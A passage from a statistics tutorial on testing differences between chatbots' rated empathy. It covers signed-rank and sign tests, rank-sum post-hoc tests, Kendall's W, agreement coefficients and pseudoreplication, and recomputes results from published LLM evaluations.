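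Even these two findings depend on using exact p-values. Before version 4.6.0, R used the normal approximation whenever there were ties, even if the user had asked for an exact result, as Viechtbauer (2021) noted in *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*. For A and C, W+ has a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 6.93. With the usual half-point continuity correction, the observed 36 is 2.53 standard deviations above the mean, which gives p = 0.0115, or 0.069 after Bonferroni correction. The result for A and D is the same, so an analyst using an older version of R would have found no significant pairs. SciPy would have given the exact values, because with ties or zeros it tries every pattern of signs for up to 13 differences and uses the approximation only for larger samples.

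The Bonferroni correction should use the number of comparisons the researcher planned. A team that wants to know only whether its new model beats each of three competitors has three tests, with a limit of 0.0167 for each. It has to choose those tests before seeing the scores, because picking the three most promising pairs afterwards involves looking at all six, and the correction should then be for six.

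### Does the Friedman test have to be significant first?

Researchers usually run pairwise tests only after a significant Friedman test, a two-stage sequence that Rajabinasab and colleagues describe as typical in machine learning. Bonferroni and Holm corrections each limit the family-wise error rate without the Friedman test, so requiring a significant Friedman result first can only reduce the number of differences found. The two stages can also give conflicting results because they use different information from the scores.

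Pairwise Wilcoxon tests still need correction after a significant Friedman test. Suppose model D is much worse than A, B and C, which are equally good. With enough prompts, D alone will make the Friedman test significant almost every time. Without correction, the chance of at least one false positive among the three comparisons between A, B and C can then approach 15%. With only three models, this problem largely disappears, because if one model differs from the other two, only one pair of equal models is left.

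### How many blocks the tests need

The smallest possible p-value occurs when one model wins every prompt that is not a tie. Only two of the 2ⁿ patterns of signs are that one-sided, so p cannot be lower than 2/2ⁿ. With seven non-zero differences the minimum is 2/128 = 0.0156, which becomes 0.094 after multiplying by six. With eight it is 0.0078, or 0.047 after correction. In a comparison of all pairs among four models, then, no pair with fewer than eight non-zero differences can be significant after a Bonferroni correction, however much better one model is. The minimum rises with the number of models:

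| Models | Pairs | Bonferroni limit | Non-zero differences needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.0083 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 9 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.0033 | 10 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.0018 | 11 |

In the example, three ties between A and B ruled out a significant difference between them. A scored higher than C and D on all eight prompts, and only a result that consistent could meet the corrected threshold. If all the differences are one point and one of them goes the other way, a comparison among four models needs at least twelve non-zero differences instead of eight.

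Holm's procedure lowers the minimum slightly. At least one pair still needs eight non-zero differences. Once three pairs have passed, the limit for the fourth is 0.05/3, so seven are enough.

Studies with few raters are the most affected if each rater is a block. Five raters who all prefer the same model give p = 0.0625 before any correction, and three give 0.25. The Friedman test can still reach significance with so few raters. Three raters who rank four models identically give an exact p-value of 0.0017. A study of that size can therefore show that the models differ, but it cannot use signed-rank tests to show which ones.

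### Subtracting ordinal scores

The most serious objection to the signed-rank test is that it subtracts scores and ranks the differences. Syiem and Velloso therefore consider it unsuitable for strictly ordinal data. The test ranks a difference between 2 and 4 above one between 4 and 5, which assumes that the first is larger, but ordinal data do not show this.

An invented example shows how much the p-value can depend on the numbers used to label the rating scale. Over ten prompts, model X always scores 4, while model Y scores 2 on eight prompts and 5 on the other two. With the usual labels of 1 to 5, X scores two points higher than Y on eight prompts and one point lower on two. The two negative differences are the smallest, so W− is only 3 and p is 0.0078. If the labels are instead 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, X scores 14 points higher on eight prompts and 25 points lower on two. The negative differences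 now have the highest ranks, so W− is 19 and p is 0.46.

The order of the scores on each prompt is the same in both versions, and the labels do not have to be extreme. All that matters is whether the step from 4 to 5 is smaller than, equal to or larger than the distance from 2 to 4:

| Step from 4 to 5, compared with 2 to 4 | W− | p |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 3 | 0.0078 |
| Equal | 11 | 0.11 |
| Larger | 19 | 0.46 |

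The third row is plausible for an empathy scale, because a rater may give a 4 to any decent reply and save the 5 for one that is moving.

The Wilcoxon test assumes only that the analyst knows which differences between ratings are larger, which is a weaker assumption than the equal steps the mean needs. For example, labels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.9 would still give p = 0.0078 for X and Y. The assumption is also harmless when one model is never rated below the other, because relabelling cannot change the signs of the differences. This applies to five of the six pairs in the worked example. For the sixth, C–D, the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 change p only from 0.69 to 0.63.

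These replies show when the signed-rank test is safe to use, but they leave it a rather narrow purpose. It suits an analyst who can put the differences in order but cannot measure them. An analyst willing to assume equal steps can consider the paired t-test, which compares means directly and which Derrick and White found "not inappropriate" for a five-point item under that assumption. An analyst who assumes nothing about the steps should not rank differences. Anyone who uses the signed-rank test on a single empathy item can at least repeat it with a few other sets of labels and report whether the decisions change.

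### Alternatives that use only order

For X's eight wins and two losses against Y, the sign test gives p = 0.11 whatever labels are used. However, it has less power, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real difference, because it ignores the sizes of the differences, which may contain real information. This makes no difference in the worked example, where the sign test gives the same six p-values as the signed-rank test.

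In 1990 the psychologist Diana Kornbrot proposed a compromise, the *rank difference test*. It ranks the scores of both models together, then applies the signed-rank test to those ranks instead of the scores. Relabelling leaves the ranks unchanged, so it cannot change the result. Kornbrot used the example of 13 people who solved problems after taking a drug or a placebo. The ordinary signed-rank test gives different p-values for the time per problem and the number of problems per minute, though both describe the same performances. The rank difference test gives the same p-value for both. According to Klamer, who wrote a software package for the test, Kornbrot recommended it over the signed-rank test for all paired data unless they come from an interval scale and have a known distribution. Klamer adds that the rank difference test is more powerful than the sign test.

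For X and Y, the eight 2s get a pooled rank of 4.5, the ten 4s get 13.5 and the two 5s get 19.5. Each of X's wins is now a difference of 9 ranks and each loss a difference of 6, so p is 0.0078 for any labels that keep the ratings in the same order.

The test still depends on distances between scores, which it derives from how often the rater used each category. As a result, ties that provide no evidence about which model is better can change the p-value. Suppose X and Y answer four more prompts and both score 5 on all of them. These ties raise the number of 5s from two to ten and the pooled rank of a 5 to 23.5. X's losses then count for 10 ranks each while its wins still count for 9, and p rises from 0.0078 to 0.46. The sign test gives p = 0.11 with or without the ties. When scores pile up at the top of the scale, as they often do for current chatbots, the sign test is the safer choice. Ordinal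 regression also uses all the scores, without fixing the distances between them in advance.

### Comparing rank sums

Another approach is to compare the models' rank sums from the Friedman test directly. If all the models are equally good and there are no ties, the difference between two rank sums has a standard deviation of √(Nk(k + 1)/6), which is 5.16 in the example. The rank sums of A and C are 30.5 and 14.5, so they differ by 16, or 3.1 standard deviations. This gives p = 0.0019, or 0.012 after a Bonferroni correction.

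The *Nemenyi test* is the best-known version. It replaces the Bonferroni correction with a single *critical difference*, based on how far apart the highest- and lowest-ranked of several equally good models tend to be by chance. With four models and eight blocks, two models' rank sums must differ by at least 13.3 for the test to count the models as different. Rajabinasab and colleagues describe the test as conservative and prone to miss differences when there are few blocks.

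Conover's version estimates the standard deviation from the variation in ranks that remains after allowing for differences between models, instead of deriving it from the null hypothesis. In the example, the estimate is only 2.44 because the rater ordered the models so consistently. The two ways of comparing rank sums lead to quite different conclusions. All p-values below include a Bonferroni correction.

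| Pair | Difference in rank sums | Signed-rank | Rank sums, normal approximation | Conover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–D | 18.5 | 0.047 | 0.002 | < 0.001 |
| A–C | 16 | 0.047 | 0.012 | < 0.001 |
| B–D | 11 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| B–C | 8.5 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.013 |
| A–B | 7.5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.035 |
| C–D | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Conover's method finds five significant pairs, and the other methods find two. Its result for A and B is somewhat suspect because the exact p-value for five wins and no losses is 0.0625 even before correction. Conover's p-value is much lower because it uses the variation in the ranks of all four models and relies on an approximation that may be unreliable with eight blocks.

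Eisinga and colleagues (2017), in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, calculated the exact distribution of the difference between two rank sums instead of using the normal approximation. With four models and no ties, a rater has a 1/12 chance of ranking one particular model first and another last if the models don't differ. If three raters all do so, the exact two-sided p-value is 2/12³, or 0.0012, compared with 0.0044 from the normal approximation. Bonferroni correction raises the exact value to 0.007. The calculation assumes untied ranks, so for five-point ratings an analyst would do better to shuffle the scores within each row, as in the permutation version of the Friedman test.

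Three raters are thus enough for a significant rank-sum comparison, though a signed-rank test on the same scores could not give a p-value below 0.25. The extra evidence comes from the two models ranked between the best and the worst. If the study had included only the best and the worst, the three raters' unanimous preference would have given p = 0.25 by either method.

### When the result depends on the other models

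Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue that one reason to avoid rank-sum comparisons altogether is that whether A is better than B should not depend on which other models are in the study. The standard deviation in the formula also assumes that all the models are equally good, but researchers make these comparisons after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption.

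Their first example compares two algorithms, A and B, on 20 datasets. Each wins on ten datasets by the same margin, so the signed-rank and sign tests both give p = 1. They then add three more algorithms. On the ten datasets where B wins, all three fall between A and B, so A is four ranks behind. On the ten where A wins, none of the three falls between them, so B is only one rank behind. The mean ranks become 2 for A and 3.5 for B (higher is better). The difference of 1.5 exceeds the critical value of 1.4, so A and B are now "significantly different", although their own results have not changed.

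The same thing could easily happen in a study of empathy. Benavoli and colleagues describe a researcher who tests a new model along with several weaker versions of it. Suppose the researcher includes three weaker versions, and the new model and a rival each win 10 of the 20 prompts. When the rival wins, the new model comes second. When the new model wins, its weaker versions come next and the rival comes last. The new model's mean rank is 4.5 and the rival's is 3, again a difference of 1.5. The new model therefore appears significantly better than a rival that beat it on half the prompts.

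Including other models can also make the rank-sum test miss a real difference between two models. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, B was clearly better than A, and three further algorithms were far better than both. The sign test detected the difference between A and B in 94% of simulated studies and the rank-sum test in 4.6%. The three algorithms always ranked above A and B, so they didn't affect the difference in rank between the two, but the rank-sum formula gives that difference a standard deviation √5 times as large with five models as with two.

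The problem also appears in real data. The same paper compares seven classification programs on 54 datasets. For one pair, the signed-rank test gives p = 0.0002 regardless of which other programs are in the study. The rank-sum test finds a significant difference between the pair in only seven of the ten possible groups of four programs that include it.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend the signed-rank or sign test, with a correction for the number of comparisons. They generally favour the signed-rank test for its power, provided that the differences are roughly symmetric. Their data were accuracy scores, which can be meaningfully subtracted. The argument against rank sums still applies to a single empathy item, but the choice between the two recommended tests is closer. The sign test with Holm's procedure has the advantage that its p-values don't depend on the numbers used to label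 the ratings or on the other models.

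## Kendall's W: size of the effect and agreement in ranking

A p-value reflects both the size of a difference and the amount of data. With four models and 500 prompts, the Friedman test gives a significant result even if the spread of the rank sums is only about 0.5% of its maximum. Tomczak and Tomczak (2014), in *The need to report effect size estimates revisited*, therefore ask researchers to report the p-value with an *effect size*, a measure of how strong an effect is. For the Friedman test, they give Kendall's W.

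### From rank sums to W

Kendall and Babington Smith defined W in 1939 as S, the observed spread of the rank sums, divided by the largest value it can take. That maximum is N²k(k² − 1)/12, so

W = 12S / (N²k(k² − 1))

In the example with eight prompts and four models, S is 213.5 and its maximum is 320, so W is 0.67. W would be 1 if the models' order were the same on every prompt, and 0 if all four rank sums were equal.

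Dividing the Friedman statistic Q by its own maximum, N(k − 1), leads to the same result:

W = Q / (N(k − 1))

A reader who knows the number of blocks and models can work out W from the Q value of any published Friedman test. Many papers write Q as χ². The formula also shows why W can serve as an effect size. If the rater scored eight more prompts and gave the same scores again, Q would double from 18.57 to 37.14, but W would not change.

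With the tie-corrected Q of 18.57, W is 18.57/24, or 0.77 instead of 0.67. Software differs in which version it reports. In R, the DescTools function documented in *Kendall's Coefficient of Concordance W* leaves W uncorrected unless the user asks for the correction, while rcompanion's *kendallW* corrects by default. The gap can be much wider when most scores are equal. In the earlier case of models X, Y and Z, where all three scored 4 on twelve prompts and Z alone scored 5 on the other eight, W is 0.12 without the correction and 0.40 with it. The corrected version is better for empathy ratings, and a paper should state which one it used.

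### W as an average correlation

*Spearman's correlation* measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and W depends on the average of their 28 correlations.

To see why, consider what happens when an analyst squares the distances that make up S. Each distance is a sum over N blocks, so squaring it multiplies every block by every block, which makes N² combinations. In N of these, a block meets itself and the match is perfect. The rest are pairs of different blocks, and how well they match on average is the average Spearman correlation, r. Without ties, this gives

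W = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r

or, solved for the correlation,

r = (NW − 1) / (N − 1)

According to CBU statistics Wiki's *Two effect sizes*, r lies between −1/(N − 1) and 1. It cannot reach −1 with three or more blocks, because two blocks that both reverse the ranking of a third must agree with each other.

In the example, the formula gives an average correlation of 0.741, while averaging the 28 correlations directly gives 0.742. The difference comes from prompt 4, where three models tie. The tie makes its ranks less spread out than those of the other prompts, so prompt 4 counts for less in the corrected W than in a plain average. The formula is exact if there are no ties or if ties reduce the spread equally in every block.

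The formula for the average correlation fails badly when some blocks are completely tied, because a ranking with no order has no correlation with any other ranking. For X, Y and Z, the formula gives 0.37. But the eight prompts with any difference between the models agree perfectly, so their average correlation is 1, and for the other twelve it is undefined. The W of 0.40 is the share of prompts on which Z stood out (8/20). If many rows are completely tied, it's clearer to report that share directly.

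### What chance alone produces

If the models are equally good, the blocks rank them at random and the average correlation is expected to be 0, so the formula gives an expected W of 1/N. W is 0 only when every model has the same rank sum, which seldom happens with random rankings. With three untied rankings of four models it is impossible, because each rank sum would have to be 7.5. Some teaching material, including JoVE's *Kendall's coefficient of concordance*, incorrectly describes a W of 0 as no agreement beyond what chance would produce.

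The expected value depends only on the number of blocks:

| Blocks | Average W if ranking is random |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 44 | 0.02 |

With few blocks, W also varies a lot around this average. If three raters rank four models at random without ties, W is 0.3 or more in 45% of studies and 0.5 or more in 21%. A W of 0.5 from three raters is therefore weak evidence that they agree, whereas the same value from 44 prompts is very strong evidence that the models differ.

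The average Spearman correlation is W rescaled so that random rankings give 0 on average and complete agreement still gives 1. This makes it easier to compare across studies with different numbers of blocks.

### Consistency across prompts and agreement between raters

The meaning of W depends on how researchers arrange the same ratings in a table. If the rows are prompts and the columns are models, W measures how consistent the ranking of the models is from prompt to prompt. This is the effect size for a Friedman test that compares models across prompts. If the rows are raters and the columns are individual responses, W measures how similarly the raters rank the responses. N is then the number of raters, and k is the number of responses.

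When the rows are raters and the columns are models, W measures both the size of the effect and the raters' agreement in ranking. *Species Associations* (Legendre, 2005) explains that the Friedman test and Kendall's test use the same table and the same statistic but state different null hypotheses. Friedman's null hypothesis is that the ranked items do not differ, while Kendall's is that the raters rank them independently of one another. A large W is evidence against both, because raters are unlikely to agree on an order if they see no differences.

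The two values can be far apart in other tables. In *Evaluating large language models as tools for public health education on scoliosis*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT Thinking 5.4 and DeepSeek v3.2 20 questions about scoliosis. Nine specialists (four surgeons and five physical therapists) rated all 60 replies on a six-point scale, giving 540 ratings. They judged overall quality rather than empathy, but many empathy studies use the same design.

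The Friedman test used the 20 questions as blocks and gave a statistic of 32.53. Dividing this by 20 × 2 gives a W of 0.81. The paper reports a W of 0.226 for agreement between the reviewers over all the replies, and lower values for each model's replies separately. The average correlations below come from the formula and are approximate because of ties.

| Rows | Columns | W | Expected by chance | Average correlation |
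|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions | 3 models | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 9 reviewers | All 60 replies | 0.226 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 9 reviewers | Claude's 20 replies | 0.086 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9 reviewers | ChatGPT's 20 replies | 0.114 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 9 reviewers | DeepSeek's 20 replies | 0.081 | 0.11 | −0.03 |

So the models kept nearly the same order on every question, although any two reviewers ordered the replies in only slightly similar ways. This is partly because the question-level comparison used the reviewers' mean scores, in which many individual disagreements cancel out. The task in the second table was also harder, because the W for all 60 replies includes comparisons between replies from the same model, and the reviewers had no shared view of which of those were better. That W rises above its chance value only because the reviewers tended to put Claude's replies above the rest.

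W depends on the models being compared as well as on the raters. If a study adds a model whose replies are obviously poor, the same raters will agree more because some of the comparisons are now easy.

The W of 0.81 mostly reflects Claude's lead over the other two models. Claude had the highest mean score on 19 of the 20 questions and tied for the highest on the other. If it had ranked first on all 20 while ChatGPT and DeepSeek split second place evenly, W would still be 0.75. A high W therefore does not mean that every position in the ranking is secure. W also does not measure the size of Claude's lead, because it uses only ranks. Claude's mean was 5.53, against 4.84 and 4.86 for the other two.

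The paper concludes that the reviewers generally agreed on which model gave the better answers. The best evidence for this is that seven of the nine reviewers gave Claude the highest average rating, while the other two gave it to ChatGPT. The W of 0.226 instead measures how much the reviewers agreed on the order of 60 separate replies.

### "Small", "moderate" and "large"

Many papers call a W of 0.1 small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large, but these labels are poorly sourced. *Friedman Test Effect Size (Kendall's W Value)*, a documentation page for the popular R package rstatix, attributes them to the psychologist Jacob Cohen but cites only the article by Tomczak and Tomczak. That article gives the formula for W and its range, 0 to 1, but doesn't divide the range into small, moderate and large.

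Fiel Peres, in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, attributes the thresholds to Cohen's guidelines for w, a different measure that may have been confused with Kendall's W because they share a letter. Cohen's w is an effect size for chi-squared tests on counts, such as how many people in each group chose each answer, and it equals √(χ²/N). The formula for Kendall's W has no square root and also divides by k − 1, so thresholds for one measure do not carry over to the other.

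Fiel Peres notes that there is no consensus on how to classify W and describes two other schemes. One, by Salvatore Mangiafico, has thresholds that depend on the number of groups compared. They don't account for the number of blocks, which affects the average W expected by chance. The other uses the scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, a measure of agreement, where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as "fair" and 0.4 to 0.6 as "moderate". Unlike kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level, W is above 0 on average when rankings agree only by chance.

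The same W can therefore have different labels. The scoliosis paper describes its W of 0.226 as "fair concordance", but rstatix labels any W below 0.3 as small, even one lower than expected by chance. It also labels a W of 0.5 as large, although that is the expected value for two raters with unrelated opinions.

Fiel Peres gives an example with ten participants measured under three conditions, where Q is 6.5 and W is 0.325, a "medium" effect. By chance alone, W would average 0.1, and a W of 0.325 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.25 between participants' rankings. These two comparisons are more informative than the label "medium". Real Statistics, a website and Excel add-in, advises against judging W as if it were a correlation and converts it to an average correlation first. In its example, seven judges rank eight films with a W of 0.635, which corresponds to an average correlation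 of 0.574.

Converting W removes the distortion caused by the number of blocks, but it doesn't show how large an effect must be to matter. For empathy ratings, that depends on how much the replies differ and what the difference means to the people reading them. Reporting W with N, the average correlation and the distribution of scores lets readers judge whether the effect is large enough to matter.

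### Confidence intervals

A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for a quantity estimated from data. Software usually calculates one for W by *bootstrapping*. It draws N blocks at random from the N blocks in the study, allowing repeats, and calculates W for this new sample. It does this many times (1,000 by default in rstatix). The simplest version of the interval, the percentile interval, covers the middle 95% of the results.

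W is never negative, so a percentile interval cannot extend below 0. rcompanion therefore warns against using this interval for statistical inference. An interval from 0.05 to 0.40 does not show that W is "significantly above zero", because random rankings would also give an interval above 0. The package also offers an interval based on the normal distribution, which can include 0. This does not solve the problem, because the average W for random rankings is 1/N, not 0.

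The percentile interval also tends to be too high. A bootstrap sample usually contains some blocks more than once, and a block agrees perfectly with its own copy. Without ties, the average W over all possible bootstrap samples is

1/N + (1 − 1/N) × W

For the example with eight prompts, this is about 0.80 instead of 0.77, which hardly matters. It is 0.31 for nine raters with a W of 0.226, and 0.56 for three raters with a W of 0.33, the average under random ranking. The bias is thus worst in small studies, where researchers most need an accurate interval.

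In the copy of the documentation on RDocumentation, the author is unsure whether resampling raters or blocks gives accurate intervals, though the approach "appears to be reasonable". The author also warns that the intervals may be unreliable if W is close to 0 or very large, or if the sample is small. A bootstrap interval is a fair rough guide to precision when there are a few dozen prompts and W is moderate, but with three to five raters it is better to leave it out.

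The Friedman test already checks whether W is higher than chance would produce, so no interval is needed for that. But in Legendre's simulations, the chi-squared version of the test was too conservative with fewer than 20 judges, however many items they ranked. Under a textbook rule, it was suitable for any number of judges if they ranked more than seven items. Legendre's permutation test had the correct false positive rate throughout and was better at detecting real agreement.

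### Agreement on the order and agreement on the scores

Raters can agree about which replies are better and still give them different scores. Suppose one rater gives three replies the scores 1, 2 and 3, and a more generous rater gives them 3, 4 and 5. Their rankings are identical, so W is 1, but they never give the same reply the same score. Several other coefficients measure *absolute agreement*, meaning agreement on the scores themselves.

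*Fleiss' kappa* counts only exact matches. It subtracts the proportion of matches expected by chance, given how often the raters use each score, from the observed proportion, and divides the result by its largest possible value. *Weighted kappa*, usually for two raters, gives partial credit for near misses, so the analyst has to decide how much worse a two-point disagreement is than a one-point one. *Krippendorff's alpha* compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the scores were assigned to replies at random. It can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it has a version for ordinal data.

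The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It treats the steps between scores as equal. Its absolute-agreement form counts one rater's generosity as error, and its consistency form ignores it. For the two raters above, the results are:

| Coefficient | Value |
|---|---|
| Kendall's W | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1 |
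| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, squared distances | 0.25 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | −0.05 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.29 |

All of these values are correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose of the ratings. If every rater scores every model, agreement on the order is enough. Absolute agreement matters if different raters score different replies, because a model could then score well by being assigned generous raters. It also matters for claims about the level of the scores, such as that most of a model's replies are at least "moderately empathetic".

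The scoliosis study by Wang and colleagues reports most of these coefficients. Over all 60 replies, Fleiss' kappa was 0.107, Krippendorff's alpha 0.109 and the intraclass correlation for a single reviewer 0.140. W was 0.226, about twice as high as kappa and alpha, but nine random rankings would give about half that W on average. The average correlation between the reviewers' rankings was 0.13, close to the other three figures, so the reviewers agreed little better on the order than on the scores. The paper instead takes the higher W as a sign that they largely agreed on relative quality even though their scores differed. Their agreement was statistically significant (p < 0.001 for W) but weak by every measure.

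The paper also gives an intraclass correlation of 0.595 for the average of all nine reviewers, which it calls moderate. This is the reliability of the panel's mean scores, and it follows almost exactly from the single-reviewer figure: 9 × 0.14 / (1 + 8 × 0.14) = 0.594. Averaging more reviewers makes the mean more stable even if any two of them agree very little. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.9 would require 56 such reviewers. The averaged figure is the relevant one for a study that draws its conclusions from panel means, but it is not evidence that individual reviewers agreed.

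Simple percentages can overstate agreement between reviewers. Pairs of reviewers gave Claude's replies the same score 50.8% of the time, the highest figure for any model, yet kappa for those replies was only 0.022. About two thirds of Claude's ratings were 6s and a quarter were 5s, so two ratings picked at random would match about half the time. When empathy scores cluster near the top of the scale, raters likewise give matching scores often but barely agree about which replies are better.

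### When a panel is divided

A low W can mean that raters have no clear preferences or that they have clear but conflicting ones. If ten raters rank four models from A to D and ten others rank them from D to A, W is 0, even though all 20 have clear preferences. The correlations between pairs of raters would show the split.

In Legendre's example with real data, 35 mite species act as judges, each ranking 70 soil samples by its abundance in them. Across all the species, W was only 0.069, slightly above the 0.029 expected by chance, though the permutation test was highly significant (p = 0.0001). Legendre then split the species into two groups by their correlations. W rose to 0.31 within one group and 0.29 within the other because the groups preferred different conditions. Some of that increase was inevitable, since he formed the groups from the same data, but the groups also matched differences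 in the soil's water content.

He also proposes a test for a single judge. A computer shuffles only that judge's ranks and recalculates W many times. Shuffling usually lowers W if the judge agrees with the others and makes little difference if not. In an example with four species and ten sites, W was 0.44. One species had an average correlation of −0.17 with the other three and showed no significant agreement with them (p = 0.71). When testing several judges, he applies Holm's correction. The method can identify a rater who disagrees with the others, but it can't show whether the remaining raters form one group or several, so he recommends looking for groups first.

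Defining the groups of raters in an empathy study is safer before looking at the scores. The scoliosis paper suggests that surgeons and physical therapists may have valued different things in a reply, and an analyst with the ratings could check this by measuring agreement within each profession. Random ranking gives an expected W of 0.25 for the four surgeons and 0.20 for the five therapists, compared with 0.11 for the whole panel, so the comparison should use average correlations instead.

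## What counts as a block: a published evaluation recomputed

The choice of rows affects the p-value as well as W. The Friedman test needs exactly one score for each model in each block, as the software company TIBCO explains in its documentation. If three raters score four models' replies to 50 prompts, they produce 600 scores, or 150 per model. An analyst can arrange these in three ways:

| Block | Number of blocks | Score in each cell | The result generalises to |
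|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 50 | Average or median of the three raters' scores | Other prompts, with the same raters |
| Rater | 3 | Average or median of the rater's 50 scores | Other raters, with the same prompts |
| Rater–prompt pair | 150 | One rater's score for one reply | Neither, unless the pairs are independent |

A p-value describes what chance could produce in a new sample of blocks. With prompts as blocks, the new sample has different prompts but the same three raters. A significant result then means that these three raters tend to rate some models higher than others on prompts of this kind. With raters as blocks, the new sample has different raters but the same 50 prompts.

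The right choice of block depends on the claim. A clinic whose three reviewers check every chatbot reply can treat those reviewers as fixed and use prompts as blocks. A study claiming that people in general find one model more empathetic has to treat its raters as a sample, and three raters are a very small sample.

If prompts are the blocks, one advantage of the median over the average is that renumbering the scale in the same order cannot change which of two replies scores higher, because the median of three scores is always one of those scores. However, medians produce more ties, and with an even number of raters the median can fall between two scores, in which case renumbering can change the result.

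### Pseudoreplication

The Friedman test requires independent blocks, as the documentation for IMSL's *FRDMN* notes. Rater–prompt pairs don't meet this requirement, because all 150 come from the same three people rating 200 replies. Using them as blocks does avoid averaging, and it gives more blocks than using the 50 prompts or the three raters.

Counting dependent observations as if they were independent is called *pseudoreplication*. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced the term. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects* quotes his definition, which includes experiments whose "replicates are not statistically independent". Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, report that more than half of published experiments in some fields of biology have this problem.

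*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* uses an example to show how much the choice of sample unit can matter. A researcher measures two rats ten times each to test whether they come from a population with an average of 50. The p-value is 0.00000027 if the 20 measurements are treated as independent, but 0.287 if the two rats are treated as the sample. Measuring the same rats more times gives a more precise estimate for those two, but little information about other rats.

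Rater–prompt pairs have the same problem in two ways. First, the raters read the same replies, so if a model happens to write an unusually good reply to one prompt, that luck appears in three rows. If the three raters always rank the four replies to a prompt identically, Q is three times as large with 150 rows as with 50, although the extra rows add no information. A Q of 3, which is typical of equally good models (p = 0.39), becomes 9 (p = 0.03). The test would find a difference between equally good models in about 46% of studies instead of 5%.

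The other problem is that each rater contributes 50 rows. Ranking within rows removes differences in harshness but not in taste. A rater who dislikes effusive replies will mark down an effusive model on prompt after prompt.

In an extreme case, each of the three raters has a fixed order of preference for the four models, unrelated to the other raters' orders, and follows it on every prompt. Among raters in general, the models are equally popular. But three untied rankings of four models cannot give equal rank sums, and repeating each ranking over 50 prompts multiplies the differences by 50. With 150 rows, Q is then at least 10, so p is always below 0.02. Using prompts as blocks would also give a significant result, which would be correct for these three raters, whose combined preferences favour some models, but wrong for raters in general. Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*,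 warns of both more false positives and conclusions about the wrong population.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. For 50 rows from the same rater, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a design effect of 5.9, so 150 rows carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. *GYROval* recommends analysing one average per question, which means using prompts as blocks. This accounts for the shared replies but still treats the raters as fixed.

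### When three raters disagree about the models

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, compared the two choices on real data. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in emojis, and three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5. Every rater scored every model on every item, which is the usual design, although they were not rating empathy.

When the authors averaged the raters' scores and compared the models across sentences, 19 of the 28 pairs differed significantly, and 13 still did after Holm's correction. With raters as the unit of analysis, no pair differed significantly. A test with only three raters has very little power, so this result alone does not show that the models were equally good. The directions of the differences are more informative. All three raters favoured the same model in only five of the 28 pairs, and about seven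 would be expected if each rater chose at random. Removing one rater changed the top model in two of the three possible cases, and Claude 3 Haiku came first or last depending on which rater they removed.

Adding sentences would not have solved this. Sadab and Sakhawat measure the reliability of the models' average scores with a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1:

G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛᵣ/nᵣ + σ²ₚₛ/nₚ + σ²ₚₛᵣ/(nₚnᵣ))

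The numerator is the variance between models. The other terms are the variance from raters' tastes for particular models (σ²ₛᵣ), the variance from models doing better on some sentences than others (σ²ₚₛ), and the remaining variance (σ²ₚₛᵣ). Only adding raters (nᵣ) reduces the effect of taste, so adding sentences (nₚ) helps only up to a point. The estimated G is 0.336. Reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters with the same sentences, and with three raters no number of sentences would be enough.

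Even 27 raters may be too few. The models' average scores varied less than the raters' disagreement about the models alone would produce, so the standard estimate of the true variance between models would be zero. But these raters agreed unusually little (ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014), and a panel with more similar tastes would need fewer people.

The problem also appears in larger panels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used safety labels from 123 people who each rated the same 350 conversations. They simulated comparisons between two models, randomly altering 30% of one model's responses. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 if the simulation drew new raters for every conversation, and 0.045 if it kept the same raters throughout. In a dataset of toxic comments,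 accounting for shared raters increased the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

### Recomputing a published evaluation

The study by Al Kafi and colleagues does not identify its blocks, which makes its result difficult to interpret. It compared two small general-purpose models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-Mini, with two larger models further trained on mental health data, MentalHealthBot and TherapyBot. An automated judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, produced the main scores and ranked Qwen2.5-3B first. The human ratings matter because they provide a check by judges unrelated to any of the models compared.

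The paper gives a total of 200 human annotations, but three students rating 200 replies each would produce 600. If the total had really been 200, with one rating per reply, the authors could not have calculated Fleiss' kappa, which requires several ratings of the same reply. They report the following results:

| Result | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.78 |
| Friedman test | χ²(3) = 18.42, p < 0.001 |
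| Kendall's W | 0.62 |
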